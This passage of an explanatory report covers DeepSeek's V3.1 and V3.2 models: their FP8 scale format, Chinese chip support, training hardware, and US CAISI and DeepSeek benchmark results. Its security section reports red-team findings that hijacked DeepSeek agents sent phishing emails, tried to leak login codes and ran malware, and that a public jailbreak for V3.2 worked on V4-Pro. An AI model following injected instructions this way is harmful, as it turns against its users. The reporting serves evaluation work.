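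The format's history supports Trivium's view. Staff at Microsoft, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm wrote the standard, which dates from September 2023. Nvidia's Blackwell chips handle UE8M0 scales directly in hardware, so V3.1's format suits the latest American chips at least as well as any Chinese chip.

DeepSeek's comment can still be accurate. A Chinese chip that follows the standard can use V3.1's weights as they are, and DeepSeek may well have known that such chips were close. Geopolitechs reports that most Chinese chips at the time natively supported only 16-bit floating-point numbers, with Cambricon and Moore Threads among the exceptions. It also cites a Phoenix News report that nearly all the leading Chinese chipmakers were in talks with DeepSeek. The comment is therefore reasonable evidence of coordination with chipmakers, but not of how well their chips perform. Wallstreetcn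 points out that a chip also needs fast links to other chips and mature software to benefit from the format.

Cambricon's earnings also supported its shares. The company made a profit of 1.03 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, before V3.1 came out, compared with a loss of 533 million yuan a year earlier (Yeo and Li, 2025, *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*).

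### The claim of a 75% saving

Part of the excitement came from a number. Geopolitechs wrote that UE8M0 reduces memory bandwidth overhead by 75%, and Cao mentioned memory savings of up to 75%. Wallstreetcn traces the figure to the scale alone, which shrinks from 32 bits to 8. The saving on a whole block depends on what the new format replaces:

| What FP8 with a UE8M0 scale replaces | Bits before | Bits after | Saving |
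|---|---|---|---|
| The 32-bit scale alone | 32 | 8 | 75% |
| 32 FP8 numbers with a 32-bit scale | 288 | 264 | 8% |
| 128 FP8 numbers with a 32-bit scale, as in V3 | 1,056 | 1,032 | 2% |
| 32 numbers of 16 bits | 512 | 264 | 48% |
| 32 numbers of 32 bits | 1,024 | 264 | 74% |

UE8M0 reduces storage by about 2% compared with V3, but only about 0.02% for V3's 128-by-128 squares. A chipmaker that moves from 16-bit numbers to FP8 saves nearly half, but almost all of that comes from FP8. The saving is close to 75% compared with 32-bit numbers, but V3 had already stopped using those to store most of its weights.

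### Day-zero support for V3.2-Exp

V3.2-Exp needed new software on every kind of chip because no existing program could run its sparse attention. The main job was writing kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes this work for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. SGLang needed a separate memory store for the lightning indexer's keys. The indexer's kernels read those keys in pages of 64 tokens, while the main attention selects single tokens, so the developers had to make SGLang support both.

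The three Chinese chipmakers released different things on or around 29 September 2025:

- **Huawei.** Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) reports that the team behind CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, published a recipe for running the model. The developers of vLLM-Ascend, a version of vLLM for Huawei's chips, added instructions for installing the new kernels. DeepSeek's model card for V3.2-Exp also links to ready-made SGLang packages for two generations of Ascend hardware.
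- **Cambricon.** The company adapted the model and published the source code of vLLM-MLU, its own version of vLLM.
- **Hygon.** The company announced that it had tuned its accelerators for immediate use of the model through its DTK software.

The guides show how much hardware the model needed:

| Hardware | Amount in the guide | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 8 chips | DeepSeek's original |
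| Nvidia H100 | 16 chips | DeepSeek's original |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | at least 32 cards | converted to 16-bit |
| Huawei Atlas 800 A2 | 2 servers with 8 units of 64 GB each | converted to another 8-bit form |
| Cambricon MLU | 4 servers with 8 cards each | DeepSeek's original download |

The Nvidia figures come from vLLM and the Cambricon figure from Cambricon's announcement. A deployment guide from the Ascend developer community gives the 32-card minimum, and vLLM-Ascend's guide, also titled *DeepSeek-V3.2*, covers the Atlas servers. Memory explains much of the difference between these counts, so they are a poor guide to speed. In 16-bit form, 671 billion parameters need about 1,340 GB, which would fill 21 cards of 64 GB before counting the key-value cache.

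The Ascend guides tell users to download converted weights, so they don't support Tom's Hardware's conclusion that developers could deploy the same model files on Nvidia and Chinese chips with minimal changes. The guides also show that UE8M0 brought these Ascend chips no direct benefit.

Day-zero support mainly meant that the model ran and gave sensible answers. In Cambricon's first test, the model continues phrases such as "The capital of France is" for ten tokens, and the company's server example limits the context to 40,000 tokens. Cambricon says it reached industry-leading computing efficiency but gives no speeds. In vLLM-Ascend's guide, the example limits are 8,192 tokens for a single server and 68,000 for a larger installation. Users can change these limits, but they are all well below the 128K context at which sparse attention saves the most.

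Nvidia's chips also had support at launch, and Nvidia worked with the vLLM developers on the Blackwell version. vLLM's main recipe for V3.2-Exp lists support only for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips, so users of Chinese chips depended on the separate versions. DeepSeek's model card also links to an SGLang package for AMD's MI350.

### TileLang

DeepSeek published its new kernels in both TileLang and CUDA. TileLang is a language in which a programmer describes operations on blocks of data and leaves much of the chip-specific detail to a compiler. CUDA gives closer control but works only on Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek recommended the TileLang kernels for research and prototyping, because they are easier to read and change, and the CUDA kernels for speed.

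A readable TileLang kernel helps other chipmakers because it shows exactly what the operation has to compute, but they still have to make it fast on their own hardware. Cambricon similarly used Triton, another high-level language, to quickly get the model running, then wrote the performance-critical parts in BangC, its own lower-level language.

### Which chips trained the models

Training a model is much harder than running a finished one. Training also involves working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, and then combining those changes across many chips. A training run can last for weeks, so unreliable chips or slow connections do far more damage than they would when the model is answering a user's question.

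In August 2025, a week before V3.1 came out, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) summarises the report, which relied on three unnamed sources. Government officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. When technical problems persisted, the company used Nvidia's chips for training and Huawei's for running the model. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. According to SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips*, the problems included poor stability, slower links between chips and weaker software.

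TechNode's earlier report *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025), citing The Information, instead blamed R2's delay on a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips and said that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with the model's performance. Failed runs on Ascend and the H20 shortage could both have contributed, but each account rests on anonymous sources.

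V3.1's model card doesn't list the chips used to train it, but DeepSeek most likely trained both V3.1 and V3.2 on Nvidia chips. It trained V3, the starting point for all four models, on Nvidia H800s, and just before V3.1's release the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek was using Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference. DeepSeek also measured V3.2-Exp's running costs on H800s, though this is evidence only of the chips used to serve the model.

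UE8M0 isn't evidence of training on Chinese hardware either. Software on a Hopper chip can round each 32-bit scale up to a power of two and leave the rest of the computation unchanged. Mishra and colleagues emulated the Microscaling format on 3,072 Hopper chips for their 15-trillion-token training run, because chips with built-in support were not yet available for much of the work.

### Ascend chips in 2026

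DeepSeek moved closer to Chinese chipmakers with V4. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reports that DeepSeek gave them early access to the model while Nvidia and AMD were still waiting. Developers usually let the big American chipmakers prepare for a major release.

Evidence of training on Ascend followed in June. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that a team including Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, which is much more demanding than adjusting a small part of them. This is progress on the problems of 2025, but the team started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained, and Feng does not name DeepSeek as a partner. The account comes from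 a social media post by the Shenzhen government, and Feng's article gives no test scores.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and for several of its own libraries, including DeepGEMM, the attention library FlashMLA and DeepEP, which handles communication between chips. A year earlier, DeepSeek's fastest published kernels for V3.2-Exp were in CUDA, and chipmakers had to write their own equivalents. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) argue that Huawei supplies hardware DeepSeek can't otherwise buy in sufficient quantity, and that DeepSeek in return supplies the engineering that makes it useful. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. They also found many variants of the new Ascend 950 chip with different core counts and memory, which they attribute partly to manufacturing defects.

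By December, DeepSeek was running V4.1-Flash for users on the Ascend 950. It published the inference code, DeepInfer, on 1 December, with measurements from two hours of live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token and about 138 tokens per second for each response, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens.

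The short wait depends heavily on reusing cached key-value entries from earlier requests. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports a cache hit rate of 97.2%, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Each card could process about 26,000 new tokens per second at full load. A 98,000-token input with nothing in the cache would therefore use almost four seconds of one card's capacity, compared with about a tenth of a second for the average request.

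Phoenix also reports revenue of about 118 yuan per card per hour at off-peak prices. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* reports DeepSeek's claim that the system's latency and cost-efficiency are among the best in the world. DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Measuring the same traffic on both would test that claim directly, but the three reports give figures only for Ascend.

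## Test results from DeepSeek and from the US government

On 30 September 2025, the day after DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, the US government published an evaluation of three earlier DeepSeek models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), carried out the evaluation. It found that the models trailed the best American ones, most of all in cybersecurity, and were much easier to misuse. Two months later, DeepSeek published results in which V3.2 scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI has not published an evaluation of V3.2, so the two sets of results cover different models.

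### How CAISI ran its tests

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

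Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloads Chinese open-weight models from the sharing site Hugging Face and runs them on its own cloud servers, but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs. CAISI warns that tests of a Chinese developer's API could give different results, especially on security.

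### Capability scores

CAISI listed many of the scores again in December 2025, when it published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| Test | Task | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | security competition puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
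| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 77.6 |

NIST said the largest gap was in software and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. The scores show that this is a relative difference, not a difference in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 66.7 and V3.1 scored 54.8, so Opus 4's score was 12 points, or 22%, higher. On the two cyber tests, the best US model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1.

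The best US model also changes from row to row. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, and it beat gpt-oss on everything in the table except the cyber tests. NIST's summary is accurate, but the scores don't show V3.1 trailing every US model.

DeepSeek had reported 66.0 for V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified, 11 points more than CAISI measured. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says that CAISI's researchers attributed such differences to agent software, token budgets, tools and chance. These factors probably affected the American models' scores too. CAISI gave GPT-5 63.0, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 74.9. GPT-5 leads V3.1 by eight or nine points in either set of figures.

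### Cost per task

NIST reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to achieve similar results on the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini. According to Ticong, CAISI counted the full cost, including retries and tool calls. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive by this measure if it uses many of them.

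According to Daily Security Review, CAISI chose a smaller US model because its performance was close to V3.1's, and it acknowledged the limits of the comparison. The timing was a bigger problem, because DeepSeek had cut its API prices by more than 50% the day before CAISI published its figure. Work that cost a dollar on V3.1 cost about 65 cents on GPT-5-mini. If V3.2-Exp needed as many tokens as V3.1, the same work would now cost less than 50 cents on DeepSeek's API. CAISI's figure was a fair measurement of V3.1 at its old price, but it was already a poor guide for anyone choosing a model on the day it was published.

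### Security and political narratives

CAISI tested the models against agent hijacking, in which text from an outsider diverts an agent from its user's task, and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It also checked how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The figures below come from NIST, Ticong and Daily Security Review.

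| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's result | US result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents following malicious instructions, on average | R1-0528 | 12 times as likely as US frontier models | – |
| Agents sending phishing emails when attacked | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading US model) |
| Agents trying to leak two-factor login codes when attacked | R1 | 37% | 4% |
| Answering overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% |
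| Repeating misleading Party narratives in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% |
| Repeating misleading Party narratives in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% |

NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so V3.1 presumably did worse on average against both kinds of attack. In the simulated hijacking tests, agents also downloaded and ran malware. Ticong gives jailbreak ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones, but no separate figure for V3.1.

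The narrative tests used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. According to NIST's summary, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the US models. For V3.1, that ratio fits the answers in Chinese better than those in English, where its rate was about double that of the US models. Even in Chinese, V3.1 echoed these narratives in only 12% of its answers. The rates cover only the narratives that CAISI looked for, so they don't measure any harm a model could do by refusing to answer or leaving out an event.

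CAISI ran the weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the results. Deliberate training is a likely cause, but the training text may contribute too. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data and evidence that it influences answers about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

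The effect can extend to questions unrelated to China. The think tank CEIAS asked Chinese models about politics and human rights in other countries. On sensitive topics, DeepSeek switched to official Chinese messaging in about one answer in four, and Kimi in about one in three.

### Objections to the evaluation

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford develops open models, including deliberately uncensored ones, and accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak. Hartford says this is because DeepSeek spent less on safety training and open models generally have fewer safeguards than proprietary ones. For that reason, Hartford argues, CAISI should have tested Meta's Llama or models from Mistral.

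CAISI did test one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. It reported that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek's models, unlike the American ones, helped with most of the malicious requests under the jailbreak. Hartford nevertheless describes gpt-oss as very easy to jailbreak, which may be true with other methods. CAISI's tests of gpt-oss show that open weights alone don't explain DeepSeek's results, though one model is too few to establish what is normal for open models. The 12-fold hijacking figure is less informative on this point because its baseline was GPT-5 and Opus 4, both closed models.

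Another complaint, from Hartford, is that NIST blurs the difference between a model and the service that runs it. Prompts sent to DeepSeek's app or API go to servers in China, whereas a user who runs the weights locally sends DeepSeek nothing. Hartford also stresses that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights.

This is a fair objection to reading the evaluation as proof of spying, but it does not weaken the security findings, which concern the weights themselves. An agent running on a company's own server still reads emails and documents from outsiders, so it can follow malicious instructions in them. Hartford advises adding safeguards around any model, and a developer using V3.1 would have needed them.

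Hartford also objects that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks. But several of the capability tests, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, are public. Private tests also have an advantage, because developers can't train on their questions.

The political framing is hard to defend. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the release that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" and that American AI dominates. The benchmarks don't test the first claim, and the second doesn't account for V3.1's wins over Opus 4. CAISI later published several results favourable to Chinese models, which suggests that the framing didn't determine its measurements.

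The evaluation also had defenders. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that it confirmed long-standing warnings, and compared DeepSeek to "Huawei on steroids". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Neither man addressed the objections about method in these comments.

Part of their concern was how fast the models were spreading. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models rose by 135% over the same period, according to CryptoRank. Ticong writes that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, and that this was about 25% more than the US open-weight model received in its first month.

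NIST updated its announcement on 20 November 2025 without explaining what had changed. The main findings stayed the same. Axios had reported the same 35%, 12-fold and fourfold figures on 3 October.

### DeepSeek's scores for V3.2

DeepSeek presented V3.2 in December 2025 as a model for everyday use with "GPT-5 level performance". The technical report's scores, all in thinking mode, mostly support that description:

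| Test | Task | V3.2 | GPT-5 (high) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 | harder competition mathematics | 92.5 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 83.3 | 84.5 | 90.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 25.1 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 73.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
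| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | tasks in a command line | 46.4 | 35.2 | 54.2 |
| τ²-bench | simulated customer service with tools | 80.3 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| MCP-Mark | tasks in real software services | 38.0 | 50.9 | 43.1 |

V3.2 was close to GPT-5 on most of these tests and behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on all of them. It trailed GPT-5 most clearly on MCP-Mark. DeepSeek found that V3.2 often kept rechecking its work on such tasks until the transcript exceeded the 128K context window.

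The agent scores also depend on the surrounding software. V3.2 scored 46.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 39.3 with the Terminus framework in non-thinking mode. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored between 72 and 74 in every setup DeepSeek tried, so its score of 73.1 depends less on the setup. For τ²-bench, DeepSeek had V3.2 play both the customer and the assistant, so comparisons with other published scores are less certain.

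V3.2's score on BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, depended on how DeepSeek managed the model's context window. More than a fifth of the tasks overflowed the window, and V3.2 scored 51.4. DeepSeek then tried several ways to free up space once a transcript filled 80% of the window. Summarising the transcript and starting again raised the score to as much as 60.2, with an average of 364 steps. Deleting all earlier tool calls was more efficient and raised the score to 67.6. GPT-5's listed score of 54.9 falls between V3.2's original score and these two higher ones.

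*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports three weaknesses relative to the leading closed models. The model has less world knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to using less computation in training. It usually needs more tokens to match the quality of a model such as Gemini 3 Pro, and it is worse at complex tasks.

### V3.2-Speciale and its gold medals

DeepSeek also released V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant that it trained only on reasoning and penalised less for long answers. It offered Speciale through a temporary API, without tool calls, until 15 December 2025, and published the weights. The variant scored higher than V3.2 but wrote much longer outputs. The table gives each score with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

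| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16,000) | 96.0 (23,000) | 95.0 (15,000) |
| HMMT February 2025 | 92.5 (19,000) | 99.2 (27,000) | 97.5 (16,000) |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2386 (42,000) | 2701 (77,000) | 2708 (22,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 (7,000) | 85.7 (16,000) | 91.9 (8,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1 (21,000) | 30.6 (35,000) | 37.7 (15,000) |

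Speciale matched or beat Gemini 3 Pro in mathematics. It also equalled Gemini in programming contests, but used three and a half times as many tokens. Longer reasoning helped less on the two tests that also require broad knowledge, which fits DeepSeek's account of V3.2's weaknesses.

Speciale also reached gold-medal scores on the problems of four 2025 competitions. It worked without tools or internet access and within the contests' limits on time and attempts, but DeepSeek generated many candidate solutions or had the model revise its work:

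| Competition | Score | How DeepSeek produced the answers |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 35 of 42 | repeated checking and revision |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) | 102 of 126 | repeated checking and revision |
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | 492 of 600, 10th place | 500 candidates per problem, up to 50 submitted |
| ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest | 10 of 12 problems, 2nd place | 32 candidates per problem |

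For the IOI, DeepSeek started with 500 programs per problem and discarded those that failed the sample tests or broke the length limits. V3.2-Exp then removed answers in which the model had given up or refused. From the rest, DeepSeek submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning, and the contest counted the best result on each part of a problem. Human contestants are also allowed 50 submissions, but they could not write 500 programs per problem to choose from in the time available.

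Speciale therefore won its medals with many attempts at each problem, and a user who asks once should expect worse results. The extra attempts are cheap, though. Six problems with 500 candidates each make 3,000 answers. Even if every answer reached the 128K limit, the output would cost less than $170 at V3.2-Exp's price of $0.42 per million tokens.

In the mathematics contests, the model graded its own proof and revised it until it gave the proof full marks or reached the revision limit. It solved five of the six IMO problems completely and scored zero on the sixth.

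### Outside views of V3.2 and its safety

In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges V3.2 good for its price, strongest in mathematics, and weaker in practice than its benchmarks suggest. He bases this on a small number of user reports. One user's independent benchmark, LisanBench, supports the results on reasoning and cost. V3.2-Speciale scored much higher on it than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cost about $3 to run, compared with $35. But its answers averaged 47,000 tokens at 30 to 40 tokens per second, so an average answer took about 20 minutes or more.

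Mowshowitz also points out that the technical report contains nothing about safety testing. His post quotes David Manheim, who calls this "deeply irresponsible" because DeepSeek can't recall weights after people have downloaded them. DeepSeek may have done tests that it didn't publish, but outsiders can't judge them without the results.

Later evidence suggests that V3.2's safeguards were weak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V3.2's successor, V4-Pro, for the research organisation FAR.AI. V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but a public jailbreak written for V3.2 worked on it without changes. The study gives no success rate for V3.2.

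### CAISI's later evaluations

In its next DeepSeek evaluation, in the spring of 2026, CAISI found that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it roughly eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. The two estimates differed largely because CAISI used tests that were absent from DeepSeek's report, including PortBench, a private software test on which V4-Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

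This casts doubt on DeepSeek's earlier description of V3.2 as a GPT-5-level model. If the larger V4-Pro only equalled GPT-5 in CAISI's tests almost five months later, V3.2 would probably have scored below GPT-5 on them, even though it matched GPT-5 on many of the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

CAISI's conclusion on cost reversed with V4-Pro, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, and CAISI compared only tasks that both models solved. By August, the difference in list prices had become much larger. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for an amount of output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. That comparison doesn't account for how many tokens each model needs or how good its answers are.

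CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, show that Chinese open-weight models aren't inherently weak at resisting hijacking. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on the model, and none succeeded. It was less resistant to attacks that an automated system tailored to it, but still more resistant than the other open-weight models in the test. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether, so resistance to jailbreaks gives only limited protection.

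The scores in CAISI's own tests have risen a long way since V3.1:

| Test | V3.1 | GPT-5 | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.8 | 63.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA | 79.3 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SMT 2025 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

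V3.1 failed 45% of the software repairs, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed about 10%. V3.2 scored 73.1 on the same benchmark in DeepSeek's own setup, but CAISI's scores on it tend to be lower than other evaluators', so V3.2 might well have scored below V4-Pro in CAISI's setup. The mathematics tests no longer distinguish the leading models, which is one reason CAISI now relies more on harder private tests such as PortBench.
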